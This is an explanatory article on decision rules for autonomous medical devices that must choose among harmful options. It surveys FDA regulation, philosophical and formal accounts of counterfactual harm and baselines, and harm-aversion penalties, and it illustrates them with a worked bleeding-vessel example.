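# Choosing the least harmful action when every option harms the patient: decision rules for autonomous medical systems

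## What does it mean to act on a patient when no option is harmless?

An autonomous medical system is a machine that treats a patient, for seconds or for years, without waiting for a person to approve each action. An implanted defibrillator, for example, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Other machines dose insulin, run an anaesthetic or, so far mostly in laboratories, move instruments through tissue. Usually such a machine has at least one option that does the patient no significant harm, but sometimes it has none. A defibrillator's shock hurts and may be needless, but withholding it can kill the patient. Someone has to decide in advance how the machine chooses among options that will or may injure the patient, including waiting, stopping and calling for help. The problem draws on medical ethics, decision theory and control engineering, and regulators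 have only begun to address it.

### Acting and advising

Agler (2026), an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes autonomous devices in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* as those that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". This definition is broad enough to include imaging software that helps to spot abnormalities but never touches the patient. The problem of unavoidable harm is most acute for a narrower class of machines, those that deliver electric current, drugs or gas directly into the patient or move instruments inside the body.

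Two products that Agler lists show how small the difference can be between a system that acts and one that only informs. Moon Surgical's Maestro system uses machine learning to track surgical instruments in the camera's view, and it moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre. A Covidien product tracks instruments in much the same way, but when one leaves the view it only marks the exit point on the screen, so a person still has to do something before anything moves.

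US law draws a related line for software. As Agler summarises the 21st Century Cures Act, a program that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not process medical images or physiological signals;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it makes recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional review the basis for them independently.

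A program that fails any one of the four criteria is a device, and Agler gives time-critical output as an example of failure. That makes sense, because a clinician with four seconds to respond cannot review much. Under its current guidance, FDA also considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Software that only gives advice can still do harm, since clinicians sometimes defer to a machine that is wrong, but a clinician can refuse the advice before anything is done to the patient.

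### Degrees of independence

The machines now in use differ a good deal in how much they do alone.

An implanted defibrillator classifies the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock if the rhythm meets its criteria. No doctor is present, and the patient may be unconscious. Automated insulin delivery runs all day, with a sensor that estimates blood glucose, a controller that computes a dose and a pump that delivers it. Too much insulin can cause seizures or loss of consciousness, too little lets glucose rise, and the usual insulin-only pump cannot take back a dose it has given. In the operating theatre, a closed-loop infusion system adjusts an anaesthetic in response to a signal measured from the patient, normally with an anaesthetist in the room. Too little drug risks waking the patient, and too much can cause low blood pressure.

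Surgical robots have the least independence of all, at least in hospitals. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes equipment that a surgeon uses to control and move instruments through small incisions. Robots have acted more independently in laboratories. In 2025 a robot carried out steps of a gallbladder removal on animal tissue, and *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that researchers have shown a robot can complete a complex procedure on experimental tissue, while surgeons keep control of real operations. The gallbladder experiment is good evidence about skill but much weaker evidence about choosing between harms, because tissue outside a living body has no circulation, so a bad choice cannot cause fatal bleeding or otherwise harm a patient.

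Yang, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, numbered zero to five and modelled on the existing levels for road vehicles. The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) described the upper four. A robot with "task autonomy" can do a set job such as sewing stitches. One with "conditional autonomy" can generate and perform its own tasks but mostly relies on people to make decisions. A "high autonomy" robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, and a "full autonomy" robot performs the whole operation unsupervised. Yang considered the top two levels entirely outside the FDA's authority.

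A single ladder of this kind fits simpler devices badly. A defibrillator ranks near the bottom by breadth of task, yet nobody supervises the shock. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) separates two ideas that the ladder combines. It defines automation as performing a pre-specified task in a stable environment, and autonomy as carrying out tasks in new situations without complete outside control. A defibrillator with fixed detection criteria is closer to automation, but its use still involves a choice between a needless shock and a fatal delay. The question of the least harmful option can therefore arise even for a machine that is not clever and has nothing like intentions, and its designers may have answered it years earlier when they set a threshold.

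FDA staff seem to have reached a similar view of the ladder's limits. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an August 2026 discussion paper sorts devices built on generative AI by their role, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the potential harm from a wrong output. Oversight would tighten as both autonomy and potential harm increased.

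### Where regulation stands

On 24 September 2026, FDA posted a draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices and announced a workshop on more independent machines (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The draft sets out what a manufacturer should submit before selling a surgical robot. Its 50 pages cover topics including system stability, delay between command and movement, control of instrument position, cybersecurity and clinical data (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026).

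FDA's draft guidance applies to systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). More important here, it excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although FDA notes that some of the recommendations may be relevant to both. Medmarc adds that the draft appears to be the device centre's first formal guidance on surgical robots, about three decades after the first robotic operation in the United States. FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems in that time, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

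The workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 covered the excluded machines. FDA's stated aim in *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) was to hear from manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others and to deepen its own understanding. Medmarc reports that the agenda included terminology, which suggests how early this work is. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are also on FDA's list of guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, and RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* shows that groups are already lobbying over the existing draft. Funding is moving faster than guidance, with Medmarc reporting grants of up to $175.3 million over five years from ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, for autonomous surgical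 robots, including ones that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

Autonomous devices are still regulated. Agler points out that adding autonomy can move a device from the moderate-risk class into premarket approval, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness, and that closed-loop controllers have their own guidance. But the FDA currently has no surgical guidance written for a robot that would stop a bleed by itself.

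### Harm, risk and expected harm

A harm, in the plainest sense, is something that leaves a patient worse off than some baseline, meaning a course or outcome used for comparison. Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. The severity of a harm is how bad it is if it happens, and its probability is how often it would happen over many similar cases. Device engineers use "risk" for the combination of the two, so a common bruise and a rare haemorrhage can both count as risks worth controlling.

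The usual way to take them together is the expected value, which is an average. List everything an option might lead to, multiply the severity of each result by its probability, and add up the products:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Here each p is a probability and each s is the severity that goes with it. If a needle has a one in ten chance of leaving a bruise of severity 3 and otherwise does nothing, its expected harm is 0.3. This is a long-run average over patients who each get either a bruise or nothing. The average also hides how the harm is distributed. A one in a hundred chance of a severity-50 injury has the same expected harm, 0.5, as a certain scratch of severity 0.5, but few people would feel the same about the two.

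### Why "do no harm" runs out

Medicine already has a well-known rule about harm, the principle of nonmaleficence, which Hutler and colleagues define as avoiding directly causing harm to people within some defined sphere of responsibility. They argue that a clinician may hand a risky task to a robot only if the robot will follow the duties that bind the clinician, and that nonmaleficence is the most basic of these duties. Computer scientists have given the principle little attention. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a survey of ethical principles in computing, lists two works under "Do No Harm" and more than twenty under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences.

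Taken literally, the rule forbids every harmful option, which works as long as a harmless one exists. When every option harms the patient, the rule forbids them all and gives no way to rank them. A surgeon can fall back on other principles and judgment, but a controller has to output something at the next tick of its clock, and outputting nothing is also an action with consequences for the patient.

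Hutler and colleagues offer several ways to soften the rule. One is to stop counting some injuries as harm. A surgical incision damages the body, but they hold that a surgical robot must treat a sound incision as harmless in its context and a nicked artery as an unacceptable harm. With this change, the rule no longer absurdly forbids ordinary surgery, but it does not help once the artery is already open and every remedy would cause further damage.

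Another response is to say that the rule forbids causing harm but is more lenient about letting it happen. Hutler and colleagues follow medical tradition here, and accept that the rule would then lean towards not performing a risky operation that might save a limb. Inaction then seems always to be permitted, which is a problem when its results are very bad. But they limit this permission considerably, because a robot that has taken on a task and fails to finish it may count as a cause of what follows. In their example, a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the wound causes the resulting infection. By the same reasoning, a robot that opens a vessel and then does nothing has done more than let harm happen.

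The remaining option is to hand off to a person. Hutler and colleagues want robots to call for human attention when a harm falls within their responsibility and they cannot avoid it, and to leave ethically complex tasks to trained people. This is a sensible default, but a hand-off takes time, and a patient who is bleeding or whose heart has stopped has little of it. Agler also warns that people who interact less with a device lose track of its state and the patient's, so the person who takes over may need time to catch up. And help is slow to arrive in some of the places where these machines are most promising. Agler argues that closed-loop ventilation would let each caregiver look after more patients in a pandemic, and remote and AI-guided devices are proposed partly for forward military bases with no specialist at hand. Even a fallback mode, the reduced state that a device enters when it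 can no longer run its normal control safely, is a way of treating the patient.

Hutler and colleagues call the rule one component of an ethics for robots, and possibly not the most important one. It is still useful as a minimum standard, because it rules out the careless option whenever a harmless one exists.

### A bleeding vessel

In a hypothetical case, a surgical robot is working alone on one stage of an operation when a vessel starts to bleed. The severity of harm ranges from 0 (no injury) to 100 (death). The robot has three options.

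CLAMP closes the vessel mechanically. This stops the bleeding but damages the tissue that the vessel fed, and the harm is 12 every time. CAUTERISE burns the vessel shut. Nine times in ten this leaves a trivial burn, and one time in ten the heat injures something important nearby. WITHDRAW takes the instruments out and calls a surgeon, who usually arrives in time to repair the vessel with no lasting injury. One time in twenty the surgeon is too late and the patient dies.

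| Option | Possible results | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| CLAMP | 12 for certain | 12 |
| CAUTERISE | 2 with probability 90%; 60 with probability 10% | 1.8 + 6 = 7.8 |
| WITHDRAW | 0 with probability 95%; 100 with probability 5% | 0 + 5 = 5 |

All of these numbers are invented. A real robot would have to estimate each one from noisy sensor data while the patient was bleeding.

Strictly interpreted, "do no harm" rules out all three options. Hutler and colleagues also give a looser version, on which a clinician should pursue the treatment that is safest overall, "meaning least likely to cause harm". This version selects WITHDRAW, which injures only one patient in twenty, while CLAMP and CAUTERISE are both certain to injure the patient at least a little. But it would still select WITHDRAW if the other two options caused harm with a severity of only 0.1, because it ranks options by the probability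 of harm and not by its severity. Few surgeons would accept a 5% chance of death to spare a patient a certain but minor injury.

Expected harm, which accounts for severity, also puts WITHDRAW first. Ranking the options by their worst possible outcome reverses the order, with CLAMP first at 12, CAUTERISE second at 60 and WITHDRAW last at 100. Both rankings use the same table, which gives no basis for deciding which one a machine should use.

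The ranking by expected harm is also fragile because it depends heavily on the 5%, which is really a guess about how fast a surgeon can get there. If the chance of death while waiting were 8%, the expected harm of WITHDRAW would be 8, and CAUTERISE would have the lowest expected harm. Above 12%, as might happen at night in a small hospital, WITHDRAW would have the highest expected harm of the three.

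## What counts as harm, and compared with what?

The severity scores in the bleeding example use a patient with no injury as the zero point. A surgeon might dispute that baseline, because a clamp that destroys some tissue can seem harmful compared with no injury but lifesaving if the patient would otherwise die. In 2022, two groups of researchers turned philosophers' competing views on which comparison to make into formulas that a machine could in principle compute.

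### Better off without it

The most widely held definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms someone if, on balance, they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. Suppose an antibiotic cures a patient's infection but damages their hearing. The drug harmed the patient if the infection would have cleared by itself, but it did not harm them overall if the infection would have killed them, because living with damaged hearing is better than dying.

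The idea is simple and usually gives sensible answers, but it has difficulty with three kinds of case, all of which can arise for a machine that treats patients.

### Failing to help

Taken literally, the counterfactual account of harm treats every missed chance to help as a harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a passer-by with no duty of care who decides not to treat a patient, and the patient dies. The decision counts as a harm because the patient would have been better off if the passer-by had treated them, though most people would say that the passer-by only failed to help.

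Their solution is to measure every action against a default action, which depends on the situation. For the passer-by, the default is to leave the patient alone, so doing that causes no harm. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment, the default is to treat, so the same inaction with the same result harms the patient. A defibrillator that withholds a needed shock is more like the doctor, because its purpose is to give that shock.

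Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, takes the stricter view that someone who merely fails to act harms nobody, although the failure may be very wrong. A person who ignores a niece in their care while she drowns has done something terrible, but drowning her would have been worse. The dispute is partly about words, but it would still matter for a machine built to minimise harm, because under Immerman's definition the machine could always avoid causing harm by doing nothing.

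### A harm that was coming anyway

Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient a fatal overdose, but an undetected aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) would have burst and killed the patient a minute later. Without the overdose, the patient would have lived only one minute longer. Measuring harm against what would otherwise have happened therefore implies that the overdose did almost no harm, which few people accept. Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption, because one cause of death acts before another can.

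In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) borrow a solution from the study of causation. They ask what would have happened without the overdose if some fact about the actual events had stayed the same. Here, that fact is that the aneurysm did not kill the patient, because the overdose did so first. With that fact held fixed, the patient would have lived without the overdose, so the overdose caused the death and harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by excluding any effect the overdose had through the aneurysm. They call harm measured this way path-specific harm.

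Beckers and colleagues object that the method of Richens and colleagues lets a modeller tailor the result by choosing which paths to count. Richens and colleagues object that the method of Beckers and colleagues finds harm where there is none because it holds certain facts fixed. In their example, an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have fired instead, so the soldier would have died either way. But if one holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, and the officer's inaction counts as a harm.

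Pre-emption is also a problem when the same agent causes one harm and would otherwise have caused a worse one. Immerman discusses a man who chokes someone but would have dismembered the victim without anger-management training. The choking leaves the victim better off than the likely alternative, yet it is plainly a harm. Similarly, a faulty pump could give a double dose only because a built-in limit prevented a tenfold one. Immerman proposes comparing the action with doing nothing to the person at all, which makes both the choking and the double dose harmful.

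Johansson and Risberg (2025) point out in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this remedy fails when an agent does several things at once. In their example, a man kicks someone very hard while singing them a nice song. The victim would have been better off if the man had done nothing to them, so by this account the song counts as a harm. This is a serious problem for medical machines, which often do several things at once. If an anaesthesia system gave a damaging overdose of one drug and a helpful dose of another, the helpful dose would also count as harmful.

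### Preventing something worse

When a surgical robot clamps a vessel, it damages tissue but may save the patient's life. Whether the clamp harmed the patient seems to depend on what one wants to know. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from someone and so prevents a better thief from taking two. In the other, someone shoots a captive dead to spare them death by torture. Most people would call the theft a harm, but many would not call the shooting one. Richens and colleagues therefore distinguish direct harm, which leaves out the action's effect on the other threat, from total harm, which includes it. For a patient who would otherwise have bled to death, CLAMP has a direct harm of 12 and a total harm of zero.

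Beckers and colleagues make a similar distinction between harm and strict harm. An action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is below a default level and worse than a possible alternative. It strictly harms them only if the alternative action would have turned out at least as well.

Their main example is a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. The system's rules allow a driver ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, Bob, and injures him. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since carrying on would have injured him more. Bob says that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict depends on which options the modeller lists. The same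 would be true of a surgical robot whose makers left "call a surgeon" off the list because they judged it too slow.

All of these replies assume that there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that there may not be. They argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard theory of counterfactuals leaves the value of any event for a person indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Wingårdh goes further in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that they would not have been. For example, a heart rhythm that a defibrillator has just corrected might have corrected itself without the shock, and there may be no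 fact about whether it would have.

### Harm measured from a default action

Richens and colleagues deal with uncertainty by assuming a structural causal model. The model has observable variables, such as the patient's condition, the machine's action and the outcome, and noise variables, which stand for everything unobserved that might affect the result, such as the exact position of a nerve. A graph shows which variables directly cause which, and an equation computes each observable variable from its direct causes and its noise. The model also gives a probability for each possible state of the noise.

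Once the noise has a value, the equations settle everything else. This makes it possible to rerun the model for the same patient, with the same noise, but with a different action. The harm that an action did is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible value of y*. The symbols mean the following:

- a is the action that the machine took, x is the context (whatever the action cannot change, such as the patient's history), and y is the outcome;
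- ā is the default action;
- Yā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and y* is one value it might have had;
- P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability of that value, given what actually happened;
- U is the patient's utility, a number for how good a result is for them;
- max{0, …} keeps the difference when the default would have been better and replaces it with zero when it would have been worse.

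To predict harm before acting, one averages h over the outcomes that the action might have. This gives the expected counterfactual harm.

Richens and colleagues' leading example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate. But if the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and the difference in expected harm explains why, since the survival rates are the same.

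The formula does not supply the default action, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing one. They regard the default as part of the question, just as researchers running a drug trial have to specify what they are comparing the drug with.

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action itself can never do harm. If a doctor correctly prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, the drug has clearly harmed the patient. But if the standard drug is the default, the formula compares it with itself and gives zero. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case and would use no treatment as the default there, because the question is what the drug did, not whether the doctor followed the guidelines. That gives the right answer, but it requires someone to recognize which question is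 being asked, which a controller running unattended cannot do.

### Harm measured from a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern prefer to start from a level of wellbeing. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion to their first paper, they define the size of a harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Harm is how far the utility of the actual outcome, u(o), falls below either the default utility, d, or the utility of the outcome that an alternative would have caused, u(o′), whichever is lower. The default is roughly the level that the person could reasonably expect. The harm counts only if the action caused the outcome, and if there are several alternatives, the measure uses the one that gives the largest harm. People may disagree about d. Beckers and colleagues think this is an advantage, because it turns a vague dispute over whether, say, euthanasia harms a patient in great pain into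 a definite disagreement about the default.

Their medical example shows how much depends on d. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps the patient stable but doesn't cure them (utility 0.5), or operate, which either cures the patient (utility 1) or, with small probability p, kills them (utility 0).

| Default utility | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Least harmful when p is below 0.5 |
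|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal health) | 0.5 | p | Surgery |
| 0.5 (stable on medication) | 0 | 0.5p | Medication |

A patient who regards anything less than normal health as unacceptable has a default of 1. Medication always leaves that patient 0.5 below the default, so surgery does less expected harm. If the patient has taken the medication for years and grown used to it, a default of 0.5 is more natural. Medication then does no harm, while surgery risks a loss of 0.5, so changing the default makes medication the less harmful choice.

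Each figure is the default utility minus the outcome's utility. The full formula also accounts for what the alternative would have achieved. This changes the top row to 0.5(1 − p) for medication and 0.5p for surgery, but does not change either choice.

For the disease with two treatments, Beckers and colleagues use a cured patient as the default. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment kills them first. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, if the effects of the two treatments are independent. Both groups of researchers rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but a gap of 16% against 20% is much less striking than the other group's zero against 10%.

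### Five baselines

No treatment is the natural baseline for measuring what a drug does by itself. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this baseline, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody, and not treating would count as less harmful than treatment 2, which saves many more people. This is a good objection to a rule that only minimises harm, but it has less force against Richens and colleagues, who weigh harm against overall utility.

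Standard care is a suitable baseline for questions about negligence, and Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use it when there are several treatments to compare. Under this baseline, a device counts as harming patients if it does less for them than ordinary practice would. But the comparison doesn't reveal harm caused by the standard itself, and standards change. In an invented tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud, the standard changes from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Each change passes the test that at least as many patients gain as lose, yet at least two-thirds of patients do worse on the weak antibiotics than they would with no treatment.

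The patient's present state is the easiest baseline for a machine to measure, since it needs only a reading before treatment and another after. Immerman rejects it because of patients in slow decline. If a treatment slows the decline without stopping it, the patient ends up worse than before, and the damage done by the disease is counted as harm from the treatment. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends before-and-after comparison against such counterexamples and considers it more plausible than counterfactual comparison. But Immerman's worry is a practical one for a device that treats deteriorating patients, since the device would accumulate a harm score simply because its patients were very ill.

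Full health has the opposite fault to no treatment. Every injury counts, including those that no option could have prevented.

Measuring harm against the best available option sets a stricter standard than ordinary practice does. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no fixed default and compares pairs of actions. Under its definition, an action that is better on average still harms any patient who would have done better with the other, so the comparison identifies patients whose harm an average would hide. But if the comparison includes every possible alternative, anything short of the best treatment for that patient counts as harm, and the standard is again stricter than ordinary practice.

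### The bleeding vessel again

CLAMP always does 12 units of harm. CAUTERISE does 2 units nine times in ten and 60 units one time in ten. WITHDRAW does no harm 19 times in 20 and 100 units one time in 20. Suppose also that an unattended bleed always kills, and that the risk of a heat injury is independent of whether the surgeon would be late. The expected counterfactual harm of each option is then as follows.

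| Baseline | CLAMP | CAUTERISE | WITHDRAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No injury | 12 | 7.8 | 5 |
| CLAMP | 0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| CAUTERISE | 9 | 0 | 4.61 |
| WITHDRAW | 11.4 | 7.41 | 0 |
| Whatever would have turned out best for that patient | 11.85 | 7.65 | 4.85 |

CLAMP's harm of 11.4, measured against WITHDRAW, comes from the 95% of patients whom a surgeon would have reached in time. They would have had no lasting injury, so the clamp harms each of them by 12, and 0.95 × 12 = 11.4. The other 5% would have died, so the clamp leaves them better off and their harm counts as zero. Measured against itself, CLAMP has zero harm.

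Standard care could be any of the three options, depending on the hospital. Each option has the lowest score when it is the baseline, because the baseline always scores zero and no score can fall below zero. A machine that only minimised counterfactual harm would therefore have no reason to depart from the baseline. If the baseline were WITHDRAW, the machine could go on withdrawing even if half of its patients died waiting for the surgeon.

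The reason is the max in the formula, which counts the patients who do worse under an option and ignores those who do better. Sawant and Stensrud define interventionist harm without a max, as a lower average utility than under standard care. Changing the baseline therefore adds the same amount to every option's score and cannot alter their order. In this example WITHDRAW comes first on that measure and CLAMP last, whatever the baseline. Interventionist harm also needs less information. The max formula's score of 7.41 for CAUTERISE against WITHDRAW depends on the assumption that heat injuries and late surgeons are unrelated. Without that assumption, the score could be anywhere from 4.8 to 7.7, and no trial can determine the exact figure because no patient receives both treatments.

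### Is any baseline neutral?

Immerman sets three conditions for a good baseline. It should hold outside factors such as the patient's illness constant, it should neither help nor harm the person, and it should not depend on what anyone was obliged to do. Doing nothing to the person seems to meet all three. But in the bleeding example, doing nothing kills the patient, so every option scores zero and the baseline does not help choose between them.

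Whether an action counts as harm depends partly on when the comparison with doing nothing begins. Immerman means doing nothing during the period of the action itself. If someone poisons a drink and then knocks the glass from the victim's hand, the knock is a benefit even if it causes a slight injury. By the same reasoning, a robot that cuts a vessel and then clamps it harms the patient and then benefits them. If the comparison starts at the first incision, doing nothing means no operation and no bleeding, and the clamping is part of a harm. For a device that is already running, it is unclear what doing nothing would be. An insulin pump that stops responding to its sensor might hold its last rate or deliver nothing, and either could injure the patient.

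More radically, the philosopher Alastair Norcross rejects plain statements that an act harms someone. As Eggleston explains in *Some Acts Really Harm*, Norcross accepts only comparisons, such as that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another. Eggleston disagrees and defends the standard account. Norcross's comparisons may be enough for choosing between options, since the robot needs to know only how CLAMP compares with CAUTERISE and WITHDRAW. Courts and regulators need more, because they may have to say whether a machine harmed a patient.

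The baseline of no injury has one clear advantage for a machine's designers. No outcome can be better than it, so the max never discards anything, and the score is the expected harm from the original table. No option is favored for being the default. But this baseline is not neutral either, because it ignores the difference between dying of the disease and dying of the treatment. Treatments 1 and 2 get the same score, since one patient in five dies with each.

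## Should preventing harm count for more than giving benefit?

As the bleeding example showed, a machine that only minimised counterfactual harm would never leave its baseline, so it must also count each option's benefits. The simplest way is to give gains and losses equal weight. Many doctors would object that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and several groups of researchers have tried to express this view in a formula.

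### A price on harm

Richens and colleagues define expected benefit as the mirror image of expected harm, counting only the cases where the patient does better than under the default action. They prove that

expected utility of an action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

A machine that maximises ordinary expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To change that rate, they subtract a penalty:

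V = U − λh

Here U is the patient's utility, h is the counterfactual harm, and λ (lambda) is the harm aversion, a number the designer chooses. V is the harm-penalised utility, which equals U when λ is zero. When λ is positive, harm is worth accepting only if each unit of it brings at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

In the earlier example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients, treatments 1 and 2 had the same survival rate but expected harms of 0 and 0.1. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1. That seems right, because no additional patients die. But a large enough λ can also favour a treatment that saves fewer patients. If an improved treatment 2 cured 85% of patients and killed 15%, its expected harm would be 0.075, and treatment 1 would still score higher for any λ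 above about 0.67, even though five more patients in every hundred would die under treatment 1.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, give or take $100. Her software assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make an extra trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the extra trade, however large or small the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. It treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each action with leaving the investment alone and never lowers Alice's expected return.

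They also argue that no objective based only on what happens can avoid harm reliably. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Given a default action, two other actions and a patient who cares about the outcome, they prove that for every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make maximising it select a strictly harmful action, even if the machine retrains on new data. Maximising harm-penalised utility never does this if λ is positive. However, the theorem does not establish how likely such a change is, and the definition of "strictly harmful" relies on the disputed measure of harm. Someone who considers treatments 1 and 2 equally good has little reason to worry that ordinary methods might select treatment 2.

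### The dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tried out the penalty on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model that had been fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

In this model, y is the reduction in symptoms, a is the dose in milligrams a day, f is a smooth curve and ε is noise. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random around their estimated values, so the drug sometimes does less good than average and occasionally makes symptoms worse. The baseline is a dose of zero, so the drug does harm whenever symptoms would have improved more without it.

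The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate because medical treatments should do far more good than harm. Near the best dose, the last few milligrams added little relief and a lot of harm. A somewhat lower dose halved the expected harm and reduced the benefit by 0.2%, and an even lower dose cut the harm by 90% and the benefit by 2%.

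This experiment illustrates well that harm can be reduced with little loss of benefit near an optimum, where the benefit curve is almost flat. It is much weaker evidence on how to prescribe aripiprazole. The experiment was a calculation, and no patient's dose changed. Only symptoms counted towards utility, so side effects did not count as harms. The amount of harm also depends on the model's assumptions about how θ₁ and θ₂ vary, because no trial can observe the same patient on two doses at once.

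### How the baseline decides the result

The bleeding example shows how much the penalty depends on the baseline. In the table below, each score is the option's expected severity plus λ times its expected counterfactual harm, so a lower score is better.

| Baseline | CLAMP | CAUTERISE | WITHDRAW | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 12 | 7.8 | 5 | WITHDRAW at every λ |
| No injury | 12 + 12λ | 7.8 + 7.8λ | 5 + 5λ | WITHDRAW at every λ |
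| CLAMP | 12 | 7.8 + 4.8λ | 5 + 4.4λ | CLAMP once λ exceeds about 1.6 |
| CAUTERISE | 12 + 9λ | 7.8 | 5 + 4.61λ | CAUTERISE once λ exceeds about 0.6 |
| WITHDRAW | 12 + 11.4λ | 7.8 + 7.41λ | 5 | WITHDRAW at every λ |

If CLAMP is the baseline, WITHDRAW has an advantage of 7 units but incurs a penalty of 4.4λ, so it loses once λ exceeds 7 ÷ 4.4, or about 1.6. If WITHDRAW is the baseline, it has no penalty and already has the lowest expected severity, so no value of λ changes the result.

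A high λ therefore keeps the machine close to its baseline, whatever that is. In the dose experiment, the penalty lowered the dose because the baseline was zero. If the baseline had been 19.3 mg, the best dose would have been 19.3 mg at every λ, since any other dose would have had a smaller average effect and might have added harm. A hospital that raises λ to be cautious makes the machine favor the hospital's default. If that default is CLAMP, this means accepting an expected severity more than twice that of WITHDRAW.

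### What a trial cannot show

All the harm figures so far come from invented numbers or a fitted model, because each patient in a trial experiences only one of the outcomes being compared.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, sort patients into four groups:

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive treated** | Treatment is harmless | Treatment is useful |
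| **Would die treated** | Treatment is harmful | Treatment is useless |

A randomised trial shows what share of patients survive with the treatment and what share survive without it, but not what share would survive only with it, only without it, in both cases or in neither.

The totals still limit how many patients the treatment can have harmed. Call the survival rate s₁ with treatment and s₀ without it. Harmed patients would survive untreated and die treated, so their share cannot exceed s₀ or 1 − s₁. If treatment lowers the survival rate, it must have harmed at least enough patients to account for the drop. The share harmed is therefore

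at least max{0, s₀ − s₁} and at most min{s₀, 1 − s₁}

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. For the disease with two treatments, s₀ is 50% and s₁ is 80% for either treatment, so the share harmed by each is between zero and 20%. A trial that recorded only survival could not show that treatment 1 harms nobody while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. One would have to know how the treatments work, for example that treatment 2 kills by poisoning.

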